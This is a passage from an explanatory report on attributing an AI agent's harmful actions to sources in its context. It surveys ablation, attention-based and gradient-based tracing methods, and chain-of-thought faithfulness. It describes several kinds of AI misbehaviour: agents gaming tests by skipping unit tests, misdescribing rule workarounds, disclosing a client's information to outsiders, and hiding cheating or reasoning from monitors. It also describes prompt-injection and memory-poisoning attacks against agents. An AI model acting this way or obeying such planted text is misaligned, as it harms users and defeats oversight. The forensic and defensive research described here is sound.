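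One TracLLM experiment resembles the memory note problem. An agent that works with health records had 50 past experiences in its memory, three of them poisoned so that a trigger in the user's question would make it delete data. In the strongest version of the attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 93% of cases. TracLLM flagged five memories, including all three poisoned ones, and removing the five stopped the attack completely. The other two were included because TracLLM always returns as many memories as the investigator asks for, even if fewer are poisoned.

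Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM will find the responsible texts if it uses exact Shapley values and returns at least as many passages as there are responsible texts. The output must also occur either exactly when at least one of those texts is present or exactly when all of them are. Real agents will rarely meet this last condition. The accounts agent still pays 4 times in 100 with neither text present, and often doesn't pay when both are.

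### Scoring the steps of an agent's run

These methods treat the context as a collection of passages. An agent's context also has an order, and two studies from 2026 base their methods or tests on that order.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the run to the model one part at a time and record how the log-probability of the final action changes. They treat the parts that raise it most as candidate causes. Within each of these parts, they score each sentence by comparing the action's log-probability given only that sentence with its log-probability when only that sentence is missing.

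In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The part of the context with the highest score was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. The case involved no attacker or false statement, so a search for errors in the log would probably have missed this message. In another case, an email contained a hidden instruction to send out the user's address, and the method identified first the email and then the instruction itself.

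The sentence method's top choice matched human annotators' answers 94% of the time, against 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, but the test used only eight runs, all built for the study. The percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the advantage may be only two passages. The annotators also chose the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed, and nobody reran the agent without those sentences to check whether they had.

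Revealing the parts in order also favours whichever copy came first. In the invented case, the payment rate would rise by 51 points when the note appeared and by only 5 when the email did. An investigator could easily conclude that the fraudster's email was unimportant.

Chen and colleagues at Huawei assembled a much larger test of 1,351 agent runs, each labelled with the one part that was the primary cause of what the agent did. They compared leave-one-out with incremental attribution, their name for revealing parts in order. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

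| What the agent did | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, cause just before the action | Leave-one-out, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15% | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| All runs | 37% | 54% | – | – |

The 100% means little because those runs had only two candidates. The steep drop with distance matters more to investigators, because the cause of a harmful action is often many steps back. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the intervening steps, which offer other plausible explanations for the action. Copying probably also contributes, since the agent may have repeated the instruction in its later steps.

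Another of their results supports this. For some unsafe actions, they also labelled the steps that spread the attacker's influence and the later steps that carried out the attack. On average, the three parts that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64–90% of the steps that carried out the attack, but only 21–29% of those that spread the influence. Leave-one-out is therefore likely to rank the later steps of a long run highest.

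A language model helped write the labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. Each run also gets only one primary cause, which forces a choice that may have no right answer. In the invented case, the label would have to be either the note or the email. Liu and colleagues criticize both studies for this, arguing that different decisions within one action can have different sources.

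### Testing a tool call before it runs

AttriGuard uses the same counterfactual idea to stop an attack while the agent is working. It pauses each tool call the agent proposes and reruns the same model with the agent's earlier actions unchanged but all outside content rewritten. If the model proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard lets the original go ahead. Otherwise, it treats the agent as controlled by the outside content and blocks the call.

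The rewriting keeps the facts and is meant to remove anything that might steer the agent. It turns structured data into plain sentences and rephrases commands as descriptions. For example, an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text contains such an order. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the most effective of four standard attacks succeeded in 33% of 882 cases. With AttriGuard, none of the four succeeded in any case. The average time per task rose from about 11 seconds to 32.

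An attacker who knew how AttriGuard worked was then allowed 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 7% of the cases, compared with 30–82% against three competing defences. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The visit could pass for a normal part of the user's task, so the agent still made it after the rewriting.

False alarms were a problem on long tasks. On travel bookings, which can need up to 18 tool calls, the completion rate of an agent running on Llama 3.3 was about 20 percentage points lower even without an attack. Every legitimate call has to reappear in the second run, so each additional call increases the chance that a random difference causes a false alarm.

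An investigator could apply the same test to a saved context after an incident, using only the model's outputs and not its probabilities. However, the test would probably allow the payment in the invented case. The rewritten email would still give the false account number as a fact, and the company itself had asked for the invoice to be paid, so the same call would probably reappear. The test also rewrites all outside content at once, so a blocked call doesn't show which email or web page was responsible.

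### What to remove, and what to put in its place

How the context is divided can change the result. When Wang and colleagues divided documents into paragraphs, the five that TracLLM flagged included 99% of the paragraphs containing planted text, but only 57% of the flagged paragraphs contained any. When they used single sentences instead, TracLLM found 54% of the sentences containing planted text, and 72% of those it flagged were correct. An investigator could start with whole emails and tool outputs, then divide only the ones that affect the action.

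Deleting a part can also leave a context that would never occur in practice. If an investigator deletes the email from step 6 but leaves the command that opened it, the agent sees a command with no result. It may try again or conclude that the mailbox is broken, and that alone may lower the payment rate. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by treating a tool call and its result as one part. ContextCite's random removals are more drastic because they can take out several connected passages at once. None of these studies measures how much of a score comes from losing the text itself and how much comes from the unrealistic context that remains.

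Replacing the email avoids the gap, but each replacement asks a different question:

- An ordinary email from the same supplier, without bank details, tests whether the agent needed this message in order to pay the false account.
- The same email with the genuine account number makes the email and the note disagree. The payment rate could then fall because the agent notices the conflict, even if it would have ignored the email otherwise.
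- The same email with a different false number tests which text the agent copied. If the payment goes to the new number, the agent took it from the email.

The last of these is an easy way to investigate a question that the four payment rates don't answer, though it shows only which text the agent tends to copy in reruns.

### Cost and access to the model

Leave-one-out needs one pass for every part, and each pass covers nearly the whole context, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the computation. Tests by Liu and colleagues used about 41 passes per action for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. This is manageable when tracing one payment, but impractical for a run of several million tokens unless the investigator first uses the log to narrow down the candidates.

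These scores also require the probabilities that the acting model assigns to its recorded action, and many companies that sell access to models don't provide them. If the provider also withholds the raw reasoning, the investigator can't rebuild the context that came just before the action.

One method is to remove part of the context, have the model produce a new output, and measure how closely its wording matches the original. Wang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and found 90% of the passages planted in the context. If an agent's harmful action was a payment, counting how often it makes that payment over repeated reruns is slower but shows more directly whether the removed part led to it.

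Using another model's probabilities is riskier. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to mix glue into pizza sauce, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. TracLLM picked out the joke from 303 comments. But Wang and colleagues used Llama to score the comments, while Google's system ran on Gemini, so the test only shows how strongly the joke supports that answer in Llama.

### When there may be no culprit

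Apart from the pizza example, the TracLLM and AttriGuard results come mostly from attacks the researchers planted themselves. Planting the attacks gave them a known right answer, but it made the task easier than a real investigation because the planted instructions were often blunt and the researchers knew there was something to find.

A real incident may have no single text in the context to blame. The accounts agent might have misread a genuine email, or a dozen harmless messages might each have made it slightly more hasty. A ranking would still put one text first. Even in a real attack, the top-ranked text may be a harmless one that the action depended on. If the investigator deletes the supplier's invoice, the agent has nothing to pay, so the invoice could easily rank above the fraudster's email. Yao and colleagues make the same criticism of removal tests, saying they can report legitimate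 steps as possible sources of an attack.

As a final check, an investigator should rerun the agent several times without the top suspects. When Wang and colleagues did this on documents with three planted instructions, removing TracLLM's five suspects cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. The investigator should also remove five randomly chosen passages of similar length as a control. If this makes the harmful action rarer by about the same amount, the ranking is no better than a random choice.

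## Tracing with attention weights and gradients

Ablation changes the agent's context and measures the effect. Methods based on attention weights and gradients instead use values from inside the model as it processes the recorded run. They can score every email, note and reasoning step in one pass, while leave-one-out needs a separate pass for each. The scores are useful to an investigator only if they predict what removing a text would do.

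### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that updates a token's vector using information from earlier tokens. Every layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned settings.

A head gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ for how well it matches what the current position needs. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to combine the tokens' value vectors, vⱼ, which hold the information it passes on:

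weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ × vⱼ

This invented example shows one attention head at step 17, as the accounts agent writes the account number. The head can attend to only three earlier tokens, and each token's value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Earlier token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the context | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
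| Account number in the email | 0.4 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Account number in the note | 0.0 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The opening marker has 75% of the attention weight but supplies only a sixth of the output, because its value vector is small. The email has 15% of the weight and supplies half the output.

### Why a large weight can mislead

Real models do put most of their weight on tokens like the marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes to the opening marker. The paper also examines one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there and passes on a large value. Otherwise it puts the weight on the opening marker, which has the smallest value, so the head changes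 almost nothing.

An investigator could ignore the marker, but other tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops, also receive large attention weights. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites recent work arguing that such tokens carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes.

Attention weights are also hard to trace back to a source because, after the first layer, a head draws on vectors that already mix information from several tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that, in the last two layers of the model it studied, 30% of positions drew more on some other token than on their own. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of following the weights back through the layers to the original tokens. Both agreed better with ablation than the raw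 weights did.

An agent also copies information into its own reasoning. The accounts agent repeated the false number in its reasoning at step 14, so an attention head at step 17 could take the number from there. The email would then get very little weight, even if the agent first found the number in it.

Finally, a large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads that do different things. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a small model is given a report of an American football game and lists the lengths of one kicker's three field goals. One head puts high weights on exactly those three numbers, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful head's weights with the rest.

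### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights in an older kind of network, with a single attention layer, that classified texts and answered questions. It compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. For film reviews, the weights scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against leaving out words. For posts about hockey and baseball, no score was above 0.14.

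Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". A different set highlighted "was", and the network's prediction was almost the same. They concluded that a reader can't tell from the highlighted words why the network made its prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with the rest of its parts, so inserting different weights by hand reveals little about the real network. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one. When they trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, the weights could not be made to differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had.

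They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model. In identifying diabetes from hospital notes, the original weights gave an accuracy score of 0.75, the alternative weights 0.50 and equal weights 0.40. This suggests the original weights had captured which words mattered. But on a similar task about anaemia, the alternatives did as well as the originals.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found one part of the earlier paper convincing, its finding that attention correlates only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. This is the part that matters to an investigator, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a text. Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention predicts importance, but noisily, a middle position that has held up well. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the noise instead of arguing about whether attention explains anything.

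### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient, θ, for how far to trust it:

score(X) = Σₕ θₕ × (weight that head h puts on X)

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first puts a weight of 0.6 on the email and 0.1 on the invoice, and the second puts 0.1 on the email and 0.8 on the invoice. A plain average ranks the invoice first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If ablation shows that only the first head's weights predict how the output changes when a text is removed, AT2 might learn coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0 for the second. The email would then rank first, by 0.6 to 0.1.

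To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example outputs and randomly removed parts of the context 32 times for each. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 passes through the model, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of a single pass.

AT2 predicted the effects of ablation about as well as ContextCite, which fits new weights for every output. Plain averaging did much worse, particularly on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 also worked when the candidate sources were sentences in a model's reasoning, so an investigator could use it to find which of those sentences influenced a final answer. The tests covered summaries, questions and opinions, though, so the coefficients might not suit an agent's tool calls.

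### AttnTrace

The note and the email in the invented case cause a problem that better coefficients don't solve. A head's weights add up to 1, so if two tokens match equally well, neither can get more than half. With five equal copies, the limit is a fifth. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, call this dispersion, and they confirmed that the highest weight on any planted text falls as the number of planted texts rises. Several of them had already worked on TracLLM, the ablation-based search by Wang and colleagues. AttnTrace works as follows:

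1. Divide the context into passages and pick 40% of them at random.
2. Give the model these passages followed by the recorded output, and average the weights on each token over all heads and layers.
3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest tokens.
4. Repeat with 30 random selections and average the scores.

Step 3 uses the full stops and similar tokens that collect weight. Wang and colleagues suspect the model uses these tokens to gather information from the surrounding sentence. If so, the other tokens mostly add noise.

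The random selections reduce dispersion. The note is missing from about 60% of the selections that contain the email, and in those selections attention isn't split between the two. This makes AttnTrace partly an ablation method, but it needs only 30 passes over shortened contexts.

The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Each method selected five passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that the attacker had planted or altered, and recall is the share of all planted or altered passages that the method selected. In the test with false documents, precision and recall were equal.

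| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Planted instructions: recall | Time | False documents: precision and recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 s | 95% | 8 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 s | 80% | 135 s |
| AT2 | 87% | 71% | 3 s | 66% | 2 s |
| Plain average of all heads | 77% | 63% | 2 s | 75% | 1 s |

AttnTrace was more accurate than TracLLM and over 15 times faster. Its recall on planted instructions looks low partly because some instructions ran across two passages, so there were more than five passages to find. AT2 did worse than a plain average on the false documents, and Wang and colleagues suggest that different attention heads may matter for different tasks.

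When the model needed two planted texts together, AttnTrace and TracLLM each found 98% of the passages with planted instructions, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

Wang and colleagues also repeated TracLLM's test of the AgentPoison attack, which used three poisoned memories against the health-records agent. Like TracLLM, AttnTrace included all three among the five memories it flagged. Removing those five cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 3%.

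This is encouraging for cases like the memory note, but the note would be harder to find. The poisoned memories directly affected the agent's response. The note was loaded at step 1, and the payment came 16 steps later, after the agent had repeated the number in its own words.

### Gradient saliency

A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes when another changes slightly. For gradient saliency, the investigator gives the model the context and the recorded action, then calculates how sensitive the action's log-probability L is to each number in a token's embedding (the vector that represents the token when it enters the model). Adding up the absolute values gives the token's score:

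saliency(token i) = Σ |∂L / ∂eᵢ|

The sum runs over all the numbers in the embedding eᵢ. Scoring the entire context takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

Gradients measure the effect of changing a token slightly, which can differ from the effect of removing it. They also share leave-one-out's weakness when either of two texts would have been enough to cause the action. Plain gradients did very badly in the AttnTrace tests, where only 6% of the passages identified with them contained planted instructions and only 33% were planted false documents. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, which gets worse in long contexts.

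### Stand-in models

An investigator can read a model's attention weights and gradients only by running the model on their own machine. If the agent's model is closed, they can analyse the transcript with a different model that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues built their tool around three such models, each with only two or three billion parameters.

They also made the gradients more specific. Suppose the investigator asks where the account number came from. The software writes an alternative to the recorded action that doesn't commit to that account number. A stand-in reads the transcript and gets the two actions as options A and B. The software measures how strongly the stand-in favours the recorded action, averaging over both orders of the options, and calculates the gradient of that preference for every token. It then raises the scores of tokens related to the wording of the question:

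score(token i) = saliency(i) × exp(relevance(i) / τ)

The constant τ controls how much the wording counts. The method adds up the token scores in each step, adjusts for length, and ranks the steps by the result. If all three stand-in models rank the same step first, the method selects that step. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses from their top candidates.

These changes raised the average ranking score for one stand-in model, IBM's Granite, from 0.48 with plain gradients to 0.69 with the full method, where 1 is a perfect score.

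#### Results on A3Bench

Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 1,041 of the 1,396 questions in their A3Bench benchmark. It identified the correct source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the frontier models they asked directly. The 95% intervals overlap, and newer frontier models might do better. Accuracy also showed very large differences between kinds of question.

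| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was behind it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the tool call come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The tool does worst on the second kind of question, the one about the false account number. In 73% of its wrong answers to such questions, it chose a later step that repeated the information. In one example, a shop's agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12, used it to change another order at step 17, and then used it again to update the customer's account. The tool named step 17 as the source rather than step 12. An investigator can answer this kind of question without a model by searching the log for the value's first appearance. The tool would be more useful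 for finding the rule that allowed the payment.

Liu and colleagues also ran leave-one-out and ContextCite on the same stand-ins. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first, before the three stand-ins' answers were combined.

| Stand-in | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32% | 38% | 57% |
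| SmolLM3-3B | 34% | 37% | 54% |

The two older methods had a disadvantage because they score the whole action and take no account of the question.

#### What counts as a correct answer

The correct answers in A3Bench came from GPT-5.6 and human reviewers, who read each transcript and marked where the relevant information or rule first appeared. Nobody removed the marked step and reran the agent, so these percentages don't measure how often a method finds the cause.

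An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how far such answers can be from what happened inside the acting model. For a smaller set of questions, they used Qwen3.5-9B as the acting model, which they could run themselves. Two versions of Granite were much worse than Qwen at reproducing the agent's actions, yet their gradients ranked the correct sources higher than Qwen's own gradients did. If the correct answers had recorded what influenced Qwen's actions, it would be surprising for a model that behaves differently to find them more easily. The method seems to be good at finding text relevant to the question, which is useful but different from finding what the acting model relied on.

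AttnTrace offers somewhat stronger evidence that one model can stand in for another in tracing, because a test on the acting model confirmed the stand-in's results. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers from GPT-5 and found 92% of the passages with planted instructions. When they removed the five passages that Llama had ranked highest, the attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero.

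The AttnTrace paper also includes a realistic case. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to make AI reviewers praise the work. GPT-4o-mini reviewed one such paper and strongly recommended accepting it. Using Llama as a stand-in for GPT-4o-mini, AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

An order to ignore all previous instructions probably stands out to almost any model, but a stand-in is less likely to help when the action depended on a quirk of the model that acted. If the accounts agent paid because it treats two matching texts as confirmation, a stand-in that doesn't do this might not rank either text highly.

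### Whether an attacker can distort the scores

An attacker writes some of the text that these methods score, so they might be able to write text that controls the agent and still gets a low score. Wang and colleagues tried this against AttnTrace by automatically adjusting the wording of a planted text. They made the attack easier by having AttnTrace use only one of the model's layers and letting the attacker know which one. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. But the test had only 50 questions, with one planted text and ten harmless documents each, so it doesn't show that such an attack is impossible.

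AttnTrace's accuracy fell further when an instruction was spread over several passages. Between 78% and 84% of the passages it named were correct, and it missed 13–23% of the pieces. An investigator should therefore consider that several passages, each with a weak influence, may have caused the harmful action only in combination.

Whoever trains the model has more control over the scores than an outside attacker does. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments on small, older networks, training could change the attention weights considerably while leaving the predictions almost the same.

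### Access and proper use

Unless the provider cooperated, an expert hired by the company in the invented case would have to use a stand-in model and say so in the report. The provider could run the analysis itself, but the expert couldn't check it, and the provider may have an interest in the result.

Even an expert with full access would run into memory limits. For a context of 30,000 tokens, averaging the attention weights on Llama 3.1 8B took 75 gigabytes of graphics memory. AttnTrace took 40 gigabytes because it processes only part of the context at a time.

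These scores are most useful for choosing which parts of an agent's context to test with reruns. If the accounts agent's context has 40 parts, testing each part 100 times takes 4,000 reruns, while testing only the five highest-scoring parts takes 500. The investigator should also test the texts that contain the false account number, whatever their scores.

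## Reading the agent's reasoning and questioning it afterwards

The methods so far delete, regenerate or score the agent's chain of thought like any other text. Investigators can also read it, and many start there because it is the only part of the record in which the agent gives reasons in plain language.

A written plan can show that the agent had chosen an action well before taking it. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. A cited source, such as "the supplier's email gives a new account", shows the investigator which text to test first. A warning noted in the reasoning shows that the agent had picked out the relevant fact. If the accounts agent had written that the new number didn't match the company's records and then paid anyway, nobody could blame the loss on missing information. *Mind the GAP*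 (2026), a study of agents' tool calls, detects this pattern automatically by flagging runs in which the reasoning contains explicit language about risk and the agent then makes a forbidden call.

### How written reasoning can mislead

The agent may leave out something that influenced it, invent a reason for an action it was going to take anyway, or hold the belief it states but on bad grounds. In the hypothetical case, "confirmed" at step 14 could be any of these.

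| Failure | What it would mean at step 14 | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| An influence left out | A reminder that the invoice was overdue made the agent hasty, and it never mentioned the reminder | Removing the reminder lowers the payment rate |
| A reason invented afterwards | The agent was going to pay anyway and wrote "confirmed" because its instructions require a confirmation | The payment rate is already high before step 14 and stays high in reruns where the idea of confirmation never appears |
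| A badly founded belief | The agent took an unchecked note or email as confirmation and paid because of it | A tool output stating that nobody has contacted the supplier stops the payment |

More than one of these can be true at once. In the earlier invented reruns, the agent paid nearly as often with only one of the two texts. That counts against the version of the badly founded belief in which the agent needed the texts to agree.

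When an agent acts on a poorly supported belief, its reasoning is faithful but still wrong. An investigator who checks only whether the agent was honest would miss the error.

### Tests with planted hints

Most experiments on faithfulness test whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

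Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version on reasoning models in 2025. According to *Mind the GAP*, the rate at which those models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same six types of hint. One attributes the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another presents it as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation, and a third hides it in a tag labelled as the answer key.

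At such rates, an investigator can conclude very little from an agent's silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an email influenced the agent, and that the agent mentions an influence 20% of the time when there is one and never otherwise. If it doesn't mention the email, the chance falls only to 44%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

If agents mentioned their influences 80% of the time, silence would cut the chance to 17%.

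Nobody knows the right rate for a particular incident, because the rate changes with the test. The hints in *Lie to Me* are more explicit than Anthropic's, so models may follow and mention them more often. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on where in the input a cue appears and how it reaches the model. A rate measured on exam questions therefore can't be applied to a supplier's email that an agent reads at step 6.

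An omission also doesn't have to be deliberate, because a hint can work gradually, as it did in the experiment by Macar and colleagues.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes closer to testing for invented reasons, because the researchers knew the real reason. They planted an instruction in the model's own reasoning to leave something out of its answer. In one version, the reason for leaving out Einstein was that the model hated humans, and in a milder one it was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The planted reasoning changed the answers, but the models didn't disclose it.

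### Current models and agents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the most detailed results on a current model. After Astra performed a task, a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, using only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. In some tests, OpenAI added something to Astra's input, such as a hint, and the second model had to decide whether the addition had influenced Astra's answer.

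The second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning.

The gap didn't close on the two tests that matter most to an investigator. The added material shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so someone reading a single run would have had little reason to suspect the material's influence. On one of these tests, a set of health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than Sol's did. Investigators should therefore read what the agent told the user as well as its reasoning.

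Astra also described some of its conduct more mildly than Sol did. When it got around the rules of an impossible coding task, it often called the workaround ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard the milder wording as necessarily deliberate.

Experiments on agents suggest that written reasoning often determines the next action, even when it leaves out important influences. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave small models a history in which one file was locked and another wasn't, and then announced that the lock had changed. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 17 pairs of test histories and the unlocked one in 4. With reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Giving an agent reasoning written for the opposite situation changed which file it moved.

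*Computation, Not Memory* replaced the whole reasoning text just before the action, whereas Macar and colleagues inserted single hand-written sentences, which the model could override as it went on. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since Macar and colleagues found that their sentences had almost no effect on the final action.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that the agents it studied carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. If other agents are similar, a line such as "I will pay now" is a good guide to the agent's next action, but the reasons written above it are a worse guide to why the agent made that decision.

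*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested for a failure very close to the third one at step 14. An agent can choose the right tool, charge and amount without having established that the action is justified. When the researchers changed the available evidence, agents sometimes looked up relevant information and then acted even though the decisive piece was missing. A program scored the runs by replaying them and checking whether the required investigation had taken place, without reading the agent's reasoning. Tracing "confirmed" back through the log is the same kind of test, and it found no check with the supplier.

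The reasons an agent gives most often may also not be the ones that affect its behavior most. Kimi K2.5, which told investors about a client's mass surveillance, endorsed many motives at once. Aditya and Gerson found that removing the ethical content reduced disclosure more than any other single change, although ethics wasn't the motive the model cited most. They then changed who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If ethics were the only motive, a regulator should have been among the recipients Kimi told most often. The recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered too.

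### When the agent has to think in writing

Written reasoning is better evidence when the agent couldn't have acted without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from this idea. A monitor is reliable only if the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in readable form whenever a harmful action requires reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra didn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task needed, even when instructed to avoid detection. An agent that plans a break-in over hundreds of steps will probably have to write down parts of the plan.

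Copying an account number from an email into a payment call takes almost no reasoning. A current model could do it without writing out any reasoning first, so the reasoning at step 14 may have had little to do with the payment. To check, the investigator can switch off the agent's written reasoning, if the provider allows it, and rerun the agent from step 14 several times. If it pays about as often as it does with the reasoning on, it didn't need the reasoning to pay, though the reasoning could still have affected the original run.

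Models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers behind this estimate had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

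OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better, and models with certain changes in architecture, solve more problems without written reasoning. If that holds, ordinary progress in models will make written reasoning weaker evidence of what led to a growing range of actions, even if developers do nothing to hide it.

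### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers can also weaken this evidence by training on the reasoning text itself. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less, or by cheating just as often without writing about it. In an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Ezell and colleagues, strong pressure of this kind led models to hide their cheating. An investigator would learn very little from finding nothing suspicious in such a model's reasoning.

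For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, recommends that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. Developers can go against this advice by mistake, as when OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning of some models during training. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The company in the invented case could not know whether its agent's model had been through something similar unless the provider disclosed it.

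Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave models a question and an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

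These results show what models can do when told to, which may differ from what they do in ordinary work. 凤凰网 reports the same limit for the institute's tests, where recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. An accounts agent with no instruction to hide anything is less worrying, but the investigator should still check its standing instructions for rules about how it may reason.

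### Summaries in place of the original

All these experiments used the model's raw reasoning, but outside investigators often get only a summary written by another model, or nothing. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the chain of thought as well, because companies contribute to them voluntarily and the text can be sensitive.

A model that summarises the agent's reasoning can introduce its own mistakes. In the invented case, suppose the agent's original reasoning at step 14 was "The note and the email both give this number, so I'll treat the change as confirmed," and the summary read "The agent confirmed the supplier's new bank details." The summary leaves out what the agent relied on and makes its assumption sound like a check. An investigator who had only the summary couldn't tell whether the agent or the summarising model had introduced the mistake.

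The faithfulness rates measured on raw reasoning also don't apply to summaries. If an influence is missing from a summary, either the agent never mentioned it in its reasoning or the summarizer left it out. A short message explaining the agent's work to the user has a similar problem, since the agent wrote it for a reader and after the fact.

Some software also discards an agent's earlier reasoning before later steps. If it discarded the reasoning from step 14, the word "confirmed" could have affected the payment at step 17 only through what the agent did or wrote in between. An investigator should ask the provider for the raw reasoning around the harmful action, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the provider refuses, the report should label any reasoning it quotes as a summary.

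### Questioning the agent

Investigators can also ask the agent for its reasons. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The procedure is simple:

1. Cut the transcript at a point of interest.
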